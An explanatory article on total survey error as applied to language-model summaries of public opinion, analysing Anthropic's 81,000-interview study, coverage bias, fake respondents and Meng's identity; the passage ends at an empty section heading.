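# Total survey error in language-model summaries of public opinion

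## What is total survey error, and does it apply to a summary written by a language model?

Total survey error is the difference between a survey estimate and the true value in the population, from all sources combined. Survey researchers also use the term for the framework in which they list those sources. The margin of error that newspapers print beside a poll covers only one source, chance in the selection of respondents. The framework also includes errors that arise when the pollster can't reach some people, when others hang up, when respondents misread questions, and when a clerk types answers into the wrong column.

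Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now interview people, sort what they say and write up the results, all jobs in which these errors arise. Here, an LLM summary means a statement about a group's views, in percentages or prose, that an LLM produced from many people's words. Unlike a poll, it often has no fixed questionnaire, sampling plan or margin of error, though it may draw on many conversations (81,000 in one case). Whether the survey researcher's list of errors applies to an LLM summary depends mostly on the claims in the summary.

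### From a population to a number

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know what share of adults in its country worry about losing their job to AI. The country's adults are the target population, the people about whom the ministry will make a claim. The share who worry is the estimand, the exact quantity the study tries to estimate. The definition needs to be exact because the share among all adults may differ by many percentage points from the share among adults with jobs.

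The ministry cannot question everyone, so it needs a frame, which is a list or channel through which it can reach people, such as a population register or the holders of accounts on an online service. It draws a sample from the frame, and some of the people in the sample respond. Staff then check, correct and categorise the answers to produce edited answers. They compute the estimate from the edited answers, usually after some weighting.

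Two kinds of error can occur at each of these steps. *The total survey error framework*, a section of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, separates problems of whom researchers talk to (representation) from problems of what they learn from those conversations (measurement). A study will produce a bad estimate if it asks excellent questions of the wrong people or bad questions of a perfect sample.

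*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) sets out the errors of each branch, following a standard textbook by Robert Groves and colleagues. On the representation side, coverage error arises when the sampling frame omits part of the target population or includes people outside it. A register that omits recent migrants has this error before anyone draws a sample. Sampling error arises because the researcher questions only part of the frame. It is partly random, and may also be systematic if the procedure makes some members of the frame less likely to be selected. Nonresponse error arises when people who were invited do not take part, stop early or skip a question, and it distorts the results when they differ from the people who answered. Adjustment error arises when the researcher reweights the answers to correct the other errors and the weights fail to do so. Weighting by age and sex, for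 instance, will not correct a sample that has too many technology enthusiasts at every age.

On the measurement side, specification error is a mismatch between the concept in the estimand and the concept in the question. A ministry makes this error if it wants to know whether people are worried but asks whether AI will "change" their jobs. Measurement error is the difference between what a person thinks and what the question or conversation records. It arises when people forget, misunderstand, or give the answer that sounds respectable. (Groves and colleagues also use "measurement" for the whole branch; here "measurement error" has only the narrow sense.) Processing error arises in translating, coding, counting or summarising the answers. Coding means assigning each answer to one or more categories so that the answers can be counted.

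### Bias, variance and the limits of a large sample

Salganik suggests imagining 1,000 replications of the same survey. Their estimates will scatter. Bias is the distance between the average of those estimates and the true value, and variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average. Write θ for the true value, θ̂ for the estimate and E for the average over replications. The mean squared error, the usual measure of how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth, then splits in two:

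MSE = E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = (E[θ̂] − θ)² + Var(θ̂) = bias² + variance

Mean squared error splits into variance and squared bias because an estimate's error is its difference from the average estimate plus that average's difference from the true value. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero over the replications because the differences from the average estimate cancel out.

Suppose 40% of adults worry about losing their job to AI, but the ministry recruits through an app where 50% of users do. If nothing else goes wrong, the bias is 10 percentage points at any sample size. The variance, in squared percentage points, is 50 × 50 / *n*, where *n* is the number of respondents, so it shrinks as the sample grows.

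| Respondents | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 | 10.1 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 100.25 | 10.0 points |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.025 | 100.025 | 10.0 points |

A simple random sample of 100 adults from the whole country, if everyone responded, would have a typical error of 4.9 points, much smaller than the error from the 100,000 app users.

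The large sample is also worse in one respect than the small one from the same app. With 100 app users, the conventional 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimate and includes the true 40% a little under half the time. With 100,000 users, it runs from roughly 49.7% to 50.3% and almost never includes 40%, because the extra respondents make the estimate more precise without reducing its bias.

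Biases from different sources add together, so those with opposite signs can cancel. If a language model codes the app users' answers and misses one in five statements of worry while recording no false ones, the recorded share drops from 50% to 40%, which happens to be the correct figure. A researcher who checked only the final figure against a good benchmark would detect neither error, and on the next topic both might push the estimate in the same direction.

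Two hundred human interviewers or coders have different habits, and the effects of some of those habits average out. When one model with one prompt handles every conversation, the same tendencies affect every respondent. Adding respondents does not remove the effect of the choice of prompt, which counts as variance across replications if the researchers would have picked a different prompt on another day, and as bias if they would always have picked this one.

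### How the framework grew

Statisticians learned to quantify sampling error first. By the late 1930s survey methodologists considered quantifying it indispensable, according to *Measurement Error in Survey Operations Management*, by Edwards, Maitland and Connor. By mid-century methodologists were noticing many other kinds of error, and Groves's 1989 work helped to bring these together in one framework. In their 2010 review, *Total survey error*, Groves and Lars Lyberg describe the framework as having arisen as a way to think about the gaps between the conditions under which a probability sample gives unbiased estimates and what happens in fieldwork.

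Groves and Lyberg note that researchers can in principle estimate many of the components of total survey error, but most surveys don't use the expensive study designs this requires. They add that the framework leaves out dimensions of quality that are not statistical. They see its lasting value at the design stage, where researchers must trade costs against errors. Computing a single total error for an LLM summary is likely to be difficult too. In most cases the framework will serve as a list of possible sources of error, with estimates only for those that somebody has tested experimentally.

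Survey researchers have already extended the list of error sources once, to cover data collected without asking people questions. Paul Biemer argued in a talk, *Total Survey Error* (2014), that "Big Data" may be even more prone to error than surveys. In *Total error in a big data world*, Amaya, Biemer and Kinyon (2020) then extended the framework so that errors in the two could be compared directly. They tested it on the floor area of American homes, comparing answers from a federal energy survey with figures from three commercial databases, including the property site Zillow.

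Sen and colleagues did the same for digital traces, the posts, likes and page views that people leave on online platforms. In a trace study, the platform acts as the frame and the researcher asks no questions. They point out that the number of traces can differ from the number of people, because one person may write forty posts and some accounts belong to companies or bots. Surveys mostly avoid this problem. An LLM summary is somewhere between a survey and a trace study. People did answer questions, which is a great advantage, but the frame is often a platform, and a model that tallies statements may miscount the people who made them.

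### Where the errors enter an LLM summary

The steps in producing an LLM summary are recruitment, conversation, coding, grouping and writing. People may do some of these steps, but in the most automated version a model does everything after recruitment.

How participants are recruited determines most of the representation error. They are usually a self-selected sample, meaning that they chose to take part and their chances of selection are unknown. Coverage error comes from the recruitment channel, since an invitation inside an app reaches only people who have the app. Nonresponse error comes from people who saw the invitation and closed it. Sampling error still exists, but the textbook formula for it assumes known chances of selection, so the usual margin of error has no clear meaning here. If the researchers weight the results afterwards, adjustment error is another source of error.

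In the conversation, an AI interviewer replaces the questionnaire. The interviewer is a language model that asks questions and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Specification error and measurement error arise at this stage. A questionnaire asks everyone the same questions in the same words, whereas an adaptive interviewer may ask one person about job loss and another about loneliness, depending on what each said at the start. This adds depth and lets people raise matters that no questionnaire writer thought of. It also creates a new form of nonresponse, since a person may have a firm view on a matter that never came up.

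Coding open-ended answers introduces processing error. Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues (2025), in *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research*, warn that simple changes of prompt or model can produce very different labels for the same set of answers, both for individual respondents and in the totals. They add that researchers can use one set of answers for many purposes, such as identifying political leaning, the main narratives or the sentiment towards some actor. Each new purpose raises the question of specification error again, because the respondents were answering a different question.

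Grouping combines hundreds of codes into a few themes and compares countries, ages or occupations. Errors at this step are again processing errors, though they look more like editorial choices. A person or a model assigns "more time with my children" to either family or productivity, and bases a percentage on either all participants or only those who raised the subject.

The last stage is writing the prose. In a keynote talk, Rothschild treats errors in the write-up as a separate category, "reporting error", alongside the classical ones. The definition used here already includes summarising under processing error, but the separate name is a useful reminder that a sentence can misreport a correct table. "Many" can mean 8% or 60%, and a paragraph can leave out a dissenting fifth of the participants without changing any figure.

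### How the profession ranks the risks

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned a task force on AI, with thirteen members from universities, polling organisations, technology companies and the Census Bureau. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), the task force's report, uses total survey error as its framework. It assumes that the old principles still hold but need adapting to models that give varying outputs, change without notice and are hard to inspect. The report classifies uses of AI by the model's role.

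| Role of the model | What it does | Risk | Use in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Drafts, edits and translates questions | Manageable | High |
| Briefer | Writes up findings for an audience | Manageable | Medium |
| Analyst | Transcribes, cleans, codes, estimates | High | High |
| Data collector | Asks the questions, or answers them | High | Medium |
| Workflow | Runs several of these steps as one pipeline | Very high | Low |

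The ranking is based on what a human can check. An expert can read a draft questionnaire before it goes out, but nobody can feasibly read every exchange between an AI interviewer and its respondents, or reconstruct why it handled them differently. The risk of using an AI interviewer grows with the model's freedom. It is low if the model only switches between text and voice, moderate if it paraphrases or translates, and high if it invents new questions or changes the course of the survey.

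An LLM summary in its fullest form combines the roles of data collector, analyst and briefer. That puts it close to the workflow category, and the example the task force gives for that category is uncomfortably familiar: a chatbot holds the interviews and clusters the answers, and the researcher receives a dataset and a summary with no view of the decisions in between. (The example also has the model test its follow-up questions on simulated respondents, which an LLM summary need not do.)

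The task force's risk rating for briefers may be too low for this kind of work. It calls the risk manageable partly because a human can review the text, but it has in mind systems that turn finished tables and figures into sentences, which a reader can check against the tables. When a model writes directly from tens of thousands of transcripts, there is no table to check against, so by the task force's own reasoning the risk should be rated one step higher.

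The profession's view has also shifted within a year. In their 2025 article, Rothschild and colleagues rated the labelling of open-ended answers as high in potential and medium in risk. The task force, which shares several members with that team, rates the analyst's role as high in risk. It remarks that these tools spread quickly and with little scrutiny, whereas simulated respondents drew objections at once. Neither group wants to keep the models out. In *Large Language Models and Survey Research* (2024), Barari and Lerner of the research organisation NORC had already argued that a model is equally capable of reducing or increasing every component of total survey error. Rothschild and colleagues asked for a task force to avoid repeating what happened when online volunteer panels arrived. Some researchers embraced the new method without question, others rejected it by reflex, and the field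 was left without shared standards. They also reported that several presenters at AAPOR's 2025 conference had declined to reveal their prompts, calling them proprietary.

Some vendors sell "samples" in which a model plays all the respondents. The task force considers this "basically outside the bounds of total survey error", since the framework starts from a human being who answers. An LLM summary, by contrast, starts from real people's words. Simulating respondents is also the riskiest use on the task force's list. The Pew Research Center has since tested the idea, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

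### Which errors threaten which claim

Summaries of what people think make claims of very different strength, often within one paragraph.

| Claim | Example | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| A view exists | "Some people fear that AI is dulling their own thinking" | Measurement error, if the interviewer planted the idea; processing error, if the model garbled or made up the quotation |
| How common it is | "A third of adults fear this" | Every error on the list |
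| How views rank | "People fear this more than they fear losing their job" | Any error that affects the categories unequally; the way the categories were drawn |
| There is agreement | "People agree that humans should stay in control" | Nonresponse on the matter itself; missing groups; prose that smooths over dissent |
| What should be done | "Developers should therefore slow down" | Every error behind the facts it relies on, plus a value judgement |

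One sincere respondent is enough to show that a view exists. Coverage and nonresponse errors cannot make that claim false, because the people who are missing don't change what the others said. The same errors can make it false to claim that nobody holds a view, because the people who hold it may be the ones who are missing.

A ranking can be more reliable than the percentages behind it, because an error that shrinks every category by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. Unequal errors can change it. If 22% of participants mention privacy and 20% mention job loss, but the coding model catches 80% of the statements about privacy and 95% of those about jobs, the published figures will be 17.6% and 19%, in the wrong order. A ranking also depends on how finely the categories are divided. Splitting "work" into lost jobs, lower pay and duller tasks may move a concern from first place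 to fifth with no change in what anyone said.

Agreement is even harder to establish from open conversation. If 30% of participants bring up human control and all of them favour it, the share of all participants who favour it could be anywhere from 30% to 100%, because nobody asked the others. The model's own tendencies matter too. The task force warns that AI used for interpretation may "flatten nuance, misrepresent minority perspectives, or default toward neutrality", and each of these would make a divided group look more united than it is.

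Even a perfect estimate of public opinion would not settle what should be done. If 70% of people want something, whether a developer or a government ought to provide it also depends on rights, on the interests of the other 30% and on whether the wish rests on a mistake. The total survey error framework can help assess how accurate the 70% figure is, but it doesn't help with these other questions.

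### The objection that this is qualitative research

Researchers who run large interview projects can object that qualitative research does not estimate anything. An ethnographer who talks to thirty nurses wants to understand how nurses reason and chooses the thirty for their variety, so complaining that they are not a random sample misunderstands the work. On this view, interviews by a language model are the same kind of inquiry with more people, and coverage error and mean squared error are irrelevant.

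Much of this is right. Qualitative research has standards of its own, and a good account of why people fear something can be worth more than a precise count of how many do. AAPOR's task force counts qualitative work as "survey research" in a footnote, but that only defines the term and doesn't answer the objection.

The better reply is that researchers who publish a sentence like "32% of people want AI to save them time" have published an estimate, whatever the study calls itself. "Most people" is also an estimate, because it puts a share above one half. Such a sentence has a target population and an estimand even if its writer named neither, and it can be wrong by some number of points. The ethnographer was exempt because ethnographers didn't write sentences of this kind.

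A project can legitimately say that its percentages describe only the people who took part. The participants are then the target population, so there is no coverage error, sampling error, or nonresponse from people who declined the invitation. Measurement and processing error remain in full, and participants' views on topics that never came up are still missing. The headline must also report what these participants said rather than what people want.

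The objection also doesn't explain the size of these projects. Thirty or sixty well-chosen interviews will usually bring out the main lines of reasoning on a subject. Beyond making a project look like a poll, tens of thousands of interviews can add only rare views. Suppose one person in a thousand holds a view, and such people join and speak up as readily as anyone else. Then 100 interviews have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, while 10,000 will almost certainly include some, and about ten on average. A very large number of conversations therefore helps to show that a view exists, provided that a person or model notices those few people and does not file them under "other".

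## How did 81,000 interviews become a statement about what people want from AI?

In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which it believes is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week of December 2025. Claude also sorted the answers and picked out quotations, and a small team of researchers analysed the results. Most of the findings are percentages, and errors could affect them at each step from recruitment to writing.

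### The interviewer and its trial run

The study used Anthropic Interviewer, which is Claude with instructions for planning and conducting interviews. Anthropic (2025) introduced the tool in December 2025 and described three stages. In planning, researchers set the goals, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers edit them. In interviewing, Claude holds a text conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each participant, in the participant's own language according to Anthropic's short description of the tool. In analysis, a researcher works through the transcripts with Claude, which answers the research questions and supplies illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool groups recurring themes and counts the participants who raised each one.

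Anthropic first tried these interviews on 1,250 professionals from crowdworker platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative jobs and 125 scientists. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and about 97% felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. Those scores are good evidence that people like the format, but weaker evidence that it records their views accurately. In the interviews, 65% of participants said they use AI at work mainly as a collaborator, and 35% mainly to automate tasks. In Anthropic's logs of Claude use, the split was nearly even, with 47% collaboration and 49% automation. The two groups were different people, which may explain the gap, but Anthropic also considers it possible that people describe their own use as more collaborative than it is.

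Anthropic lists other limits of the trial. Participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers, and a text-only interviewer misses tone of voice. The planning instructions also contained the researchers' hypotheses about each group, so the questions may have leaned towards what they expected to hear.

### The invitation

The rules Anthropic published at launch opened the large study to holders of Free, Pro and Max accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. This is slightly narrower than Anthropic's description of the study as open to everyone with a Claude.ai account. Users learned of the study from a pop-up that ran for a week. Any claim about people in general therefore has coverage error, and probably nonresponse error from users who closed the pop-up.

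About 23,000 of the interviews came from North America and 15,000 from Western Europe, together nearly half of the total. About 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa. The worldwide figures seem to be unweighted, since averaging the regional sentiment figures in proportion to the number of interviews gives the published global figure. Each region's influence on the results is therefore proportional to how many of its Claude users took part. Anthropic (2026) has since started a monthly survey with the same tool that invites a small random sample of users, who can ignore the invitation.

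### The conversation

Three participants put their full conversations online, under the titles *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *Interview with Claude* (2025) and *what the ai*. All three wrote in English and all three are technically skilled, so they are hardly typical of the other 80,505. But the main questions come in the same order and in almost the same words each time:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
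2. With a magic wand, so that "AI could help you with anything in your life", what would you choose?
3. Can you describe a time when working with AI felt like a step towards that vision?
4. Might people develop or deploy AI in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value"?
5. Can you say more about something you mentioned earlier? (Claude picks the topic.)
6. Is there anything else that Anthropic should understand?

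Claude improvises follow-ups between these questions. After the magic wand question, it usually asks what the wish would make possible, and the answer can change the result. Anthropic reports that many people began with productivity, then talked about time with their families when Claude asked about the hope behind it.

Claude's follow-ups can also add wording that didn't come from the participant. The participant in *Interview with Claude* wished for an assistant that would keep a calendar and order groceries. Claude replied that the deeper goal seemed to be freeing up mental bandwidth and asked whether that was right, and the participant said yes. Claude's reading may be fair, but if people accept such readings out of politeness, the transcript contains measurement error.

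The wording of the magic-wand question matters too. Anthropic prints it in the report as a question about what AI would "do for you", and the version in the transcripts is about the participant's own life. Somebody whose greatest hope is a cure for Alzheimer's disease could easily answer with their inbox. If Anthropic wanted to learn what people hope AI will do for the world, the question has specification error, and the 9.4% who asked for societal transformation is probably too low. (When Anthropic had YouGov offer 51,993 Americans a list of hopes, curing disease came first.)

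Question 3 differs more seriously from its printed version. The report says Claude asked participants whether AI had *ever* taken a step towards their vision, and 81% said yes. In the three transcripts, Claude asked them to describe a time when it had, which assumes there was one. Participants with no example had to contradict the interviewer or describe something that didn't really fit, so measurement error probably inflates the 81%.

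Claude's opening message also asked participants not to share private matters, including health details. Many apparently shared them anyway, since the published quotations include diagnoses. Others presumably left them out, which is a form of nonresponse on the very topics, such as mental health, where Anthropic found some of its most striking stories.

### From transcripts to categories

To turn the conversations into numbers, Anthropic built classifiers using Claude. Claude read each conversation and labeled what the person wanted, whether AI had delivered it, what the person feared, their occupation if they mentioned one, and their overall sentiment. It assigned each person one main want but could assign several concerns.

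| Rank | Main want (one per person) | Share | Concern (several per person) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| 2 | Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and economy | 22.3% |
| 3 | Life management | 13.5% | Autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| 4 | Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| 5 | Financial independence | 9.7% | Governance | 14.7% |
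| 6 | Societal transformation | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| 7 | Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| 8 | Learning and growth | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| 9 | Creative expression | 5.6% | Meaning and creativity | 11.7% |
| 10 | | | Overrestriction | 11.7% |
| 11 | | | Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% |
| 12 | | | Sycophancy | 10.8% |
| 13 | | | Existential risk | 6.7% |

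Claude recorded only one main want for each participant but every concern they voiced, so it is a mistake to compare the two columns, for example by noting that more people worry about unreliability than have professional excellence as their main want. The wants add up to 98.9%, and about 1% of participants named none. The thirteen concerns add up to nearly 194%, because many participants voiced more than one. Anthropic puts the average at 2.3 concerns per person, which presumably includes rarer ones outside the table, such as bias and environmental harm. About 11% voiced no concerns.

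The single label also loses information. The participant in *anthropic research subject #80,508* wanted help with research, organising and planning for several side projects, to be "the conductor of the symphony". That could be life management, professional excellence or creative expression. Claude had to choose one, and if it consistently favours one category in such cases, the shares contain processing error. Claude judged better work to be the *main* want of 18.8% of people. The share who want any help from AI with their work is surely much larger.

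Anthropic doesn't explain in the main report how it arrived at nine wants and thirteen main concerns. It calls the wants "clusters", which suggests that software grouped the answers, as it did in the trial. The method matters because a different grouping would have produced a different ranking.

The report gives two figures for unreliability: 26.7% in the list of concerns, which Anthropic says comes from answers to question 4, and 37% in a later section, where Claude looked for any substantial discussion of the harm anywhere in the interview. Some of that gap may come from the design of the interview. In two of the three public transcripts, the participant raised a new worry only after question 6. One described a chatbot that had worsened a mental health crisis, and the other complained of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. A classifier that read only the answers to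 question 4 would have missed both worries.

The finding that 67% were positive about AI also came from a classifier. Claude never asked participants how they felt about AI overall. Anthropic rated each transcript from 1 to 7 and counted scores of 5 or more as positive. Participants had described a wish, explained why it mattered and recalled a success before a concern came up, so the score partly reflects what Claude had asked about. A regional chart labels the other 33% as negative, although 4 is the midpoint of the scale. Either no transcript scored 4 or the chart counts neutral people as negative, which would be a processing error that makes opinion look more divided than it was.

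### From categories to a headline

Anthropic then combined the nine wants into broader groups. It writes that roughly a third of the visions are about making room for life, with more time, money and mental bandwidth, and that roughly a quarter are about better work. From this it concludes that most of the visions reflect one desire, "that AI helps them live better, not simply work faster".

The first group must consist of life management, time freedom and financial independence, which total 34.3%. Professional excellence and entrepreneurship make up the work group, with 27.5%. But Anthropic's definition of financial independence includes generating income and building a business. Moving that category to the work group would change the totals to 24.6% for life and 37.2% for work. Anthropic's reading is defensible, since many participants said they wanted money for their families. Still, which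 group is larger depends on this one editorial decision, and a mistake here would be a processing error that recounting the labels could not reveal.

Claude selected quotations it judged representative, and researchers reviewed the ones chosen for publication by hand to remove identifying details. The main report mentions no similar check that the quotations were accurate or typical. Anthropic acknowledges that only 6% of the experiences people described involved emotional support, but it gives these experiences a long passage, including those of a soldier in Ukraine and a bereaved daughter, because they were among the most affecting. A reader who remembers the stories better than the percentages will overestimate how common such experiences are.

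The sentence about sentiment originally said that 67% of people globally view AI positively. A correction dated 19 March, the day after publication, changed this to 67% of *interviewees* expressing net positive sentiment. The correction rightly limits the claim to the participants, but broader language remains in headings such as "What people want from AI". *Before You Cite That Study*, a critique of research with the tool, argues that everything the tool produces is limited to "things Claude users think".

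Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It also said its next interview study would be about wellbeing, and Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports on about 2,000 users.

### The stated caveats and the missing numbers

Anthropic acknowledges the study's main limits. The participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and in many countries they were probably early adopters. The interview asked about hopes before fears, and people may have made less effort towards the end. Anthropic's companion analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), adds that Claude inferred traits such as occupation from passing remarks and may have got them wrong.

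Anthropic defends one finding, which it calls "light and shade", against these doubts. People who valued a benefit of AI were more likely than others to fear the matching harm. Those who valued emotional support, for example, were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Question 4 encourages this pattern by asking for developments contrary to the vision the person has just described. Anthropic replies that an effect of the questions should be roughly uniform, whereas the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 3.0 across the five benefit-harm pairs it measured. This range shows that the questions can't account for all of the variation, but they could still account for some of the association, since one question can raise all five ratios by different amounts.

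The main report omits some basic information and refers readers to a separate appendix for more on methods and limitations. It does not give how many people saw the pop-up or how many began the interview and gave up, so readers cannot work out a response rate from it. It also does not define a completed interview or identify who or what translated the quotations. Anthropic mentions filtering out people who did not answer the question about concerns, but not how many there were, which leaves the base of the percentages for concerns unclear. Anthropic released all 1,250 transcripts from the trial so that outsiders could code them again, but for the large study the main report offers a page of quotations to browse.

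The main report also gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers. Anthropic has published such figures before, in the appendix to a 2025 study that included emotional conversations with Claude. Human raters agreed with Claude's labels 93.9% of the time on one simple screening question, but 84.3% of the time on the type of emotional conversation. In the table of wants, personal transformation leads life management by 0.2 percentage points, or about 160 people, so even a much more accurate classifier could have put the two in the wrong order.

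## Who is left out, and can a very large number of conversations make up for it?

Anthropic's 81,000 interviews left out everyone without a Claude account. Other LLM summaries draw on usage logs, social media posts or public comments on draft government rules. All of these sources leave people out, and some people can appear in them more than once.

### Whom the usual frames miss

| Frame | Who is missing | Who may count too much |
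|---|---|---|
| Account holders of one service | Users of rival services; people who use no chatbot | People with two accounts |
| Usage logs | The same people, plus holders of idle accounts | Heavy users |
| Social media posts | People not on the platform; members who read but never post | Prolific posters, companies, bots |
| Public comments | People who never heard of the consultation or had no time for it | Organised campaigns |

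A sampling frame of all chatbot users would leave out about half of US adults, and a frame of one service's account holders would leave out more. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of US adults had ever used an AI chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

Survey organisations spend money to avoid leaving people out. Until mid-2024, Pew Research Center gave tablets and data plans to panel members who had no internet at home. It interviewed some people by telephone for its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults about AI (Pew Research Center, 2026).

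Usage logs also count conversations rather than people. If nine users have one conversation each and a tenth user has eleven, that user is 10% of the users but accounts for 55% of the conversations. Social media has the same imbalance. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2025) cite an audit of one day on X, formerly Twitter, when 40 million accounts posted 375 million times, or about nine posts each. Politics also affects who joins a platform. Cerina and Duch note that Gab attracted right-leaning users, while Twitter and Facebook historically leaned liberal.

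Public comments are the narrowest of these frames, though that matters less for their original purpose. An agency that asks for comments mainly wants arguments and facts it has overlooked, and one letter from an engineer may be more useful than ten thousand postcards. The narrowness becomes a problem when someone asks a model what share of the comments supports the rule and presents the answer as public opinion.

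### From missing people to percentage points

The size of the coverage error depends on how many people the frame misses and how different they are:

bias = share not covered × (mean of the covered − mean of the uncovered)

The formula holds because the true mean is the average of the two groups' means, weighted by group size. Suppose the frame covers 49% of adults, and 60% of them expect AI to improve their lives, compared with 30% of adults outside the frame. The true share is 0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 30 = 44.7%. A flawless survey of everyone in the frame would give 60%, which is too high by 0.51 × (60 − 30) = 15.3 points.

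A frame that misses 95% of the population has a bias of less than one point if the missing people differ from those covered by one point, while a frame that misses 10% has a bias of three points if they differ by thirty. Researchers can often find out the share not covered, but they need separate data to estimate the difference, because the frame contains no answers from the people outside it. For opinions about AI, the difference is unlikely to be zero, since AI users and non-users gave different answers in the YouGov survey that Anthropic commissioned.

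How much Claude users differ from other people also depends on the topic. They may be about as likely as others to want more time with their families, but much more or less likely to trust a chatbot with their finances. The same project can therefore have a large coverage error in one percentage and almost none in another.

### Double counting, bots and campaigns

Entries that don't belong in the data cause bias according to a similar formula, the share of false entries times the difference between their mean and that of the genuine entries. Suppose 5% of people hold some view, and a tenth of the records come from bots that answer yes or no at random. The recorded share is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%, nearly double the true share. On an evenly split question, the same bots would not bias the result. Rare views are the most affected, which is a problem because finding them is the best reason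 for holding so many interviews.

Pollsters who use opt-in samples, made up of people who volunteer for online surveys, already have this problem. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that fake respondents, whether AI-enabled bot farms or people trying to make money, have become more sophisticated and harder to remove. These fake respondents particularly distort estimates for young and Hispanic adults.

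Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) describes a test of three methods of screening out bogus respondents. One method, matching respondents to official voter files, increased the error because it removed genuine people. Random recruitment works better because, although one person can run several AI-driven accounts in an opt-in survey, as Pew explained in a Q&A in May 2026, they can't volunteer those accounts for a panel whose members are chosen at random.

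An AI interview is open to the same abuse, since a language model can converse fluently for fifteen minutes at almost no cost. Anthropic's rule that accounts had to be two weeks old would have stopped people from using new accounts opened after they heard about the study, but not from using several old ones.

Campaigns can supply most of the comments in a sampling frame. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million, and one college student on the other side produced 7.7 million. Software can remove identical letters, but a language model can now word each letter differently. Removing duplicates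 also discards comments from real people who signed a form letter because they agreed with it.

### Meng's identity

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact expression for the error of any sample average, however the sample came about. The derivation takes five steps:

1. Give each of the *N* people in the population a number R, which is 1 for those who took part and 0 for the rest. Let Y be each person's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If *n* people took part, the average of R is f = *n*/*N*, the share of the population observed.
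2. The participants' average answer is the sum of R × Y divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by *N* turns this into mean(RY)/f.
3. The error is that figure minus the population average, or (mean(RY) − f × mean(Y))/f. The top of this fraction is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how far taking part and answering yes go together.
4. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Call the standard deviation of the answers σ.
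5. Putting these in and dividing by f gives the identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is about 1/√*N*. In a self-selected sample, ρ can be larger because selection isn't random.

If we use the 80,508 interviewees to represent the world's roughly 5.7 billion adults, the observed share is f = 0.0000141, so √((1 − f)/f) is about 266. On an evenly split question, the standard deviation σ is 0.5. If the correlation between taking part and answering yes is 0.0005, the error is 0.0005 × 266 × 0.5 = 0.067, or about 6.7 percentage points.

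A simple random sample of *m* people has a typical error of σ/√*m*. Setting this equal to 6.7 points gives an *m* of about 56, which is the effective sample size of the 80,508 interviews for this question.

The correlation of 0.0005 is an assumption. Nobody has measured the true one for these interviews, and it would vary from question to question. It also sounds much smaller than it is. With so few people observed, the correlation on an evenly split question could not exceed 0.0038 even if every single participant held the view. A correlation of 0.0005 means that about 16 in every million people who hold the view took part, against 12 in every million who don't. The participation rates are easier to judge than the correlation:

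| How much likelier holders of the view are to take part | Correlation | Result when the truth is 50% | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00009 | 51.2% | 1,700 |
| 10% | 0.00018 | 52.4% | 440 |
| 31% | 0.0005 | 56.7% | 56 |
| Twice as likely | 0.0013 | 66.7% | 9 |

The last row is at least as plausible as the first for a view such as "AI has been good for me", because people who disliked Claude had mostly stopped using it before the pop-up appeared. The first row may be more accurate for a view about family life.

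More interviews would reduce the 6.7-point error only if they brought in the kinds of people who were missing. In Meng's formula, the middle factor shrinks as f grows, but this reduces the error only if the correlation stays the same. If another 80,000 people came in through the same pop-up, those who hold the view would still be 31% more likely to take part. The correlation would rise just enough to cancel the drop in the middle factor, and the error would not change.

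For the same reason, a correlation estimated for one project can't be assumed to hold for another. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a large 2016 election survey and voting for Donald Trump. At that correlation, he calculated, answers from 2.3 million Americans would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400. A correlation of that size would be mathematically impossible for the 80,508 interviews on an evenly split question.

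### The vaccine surveys

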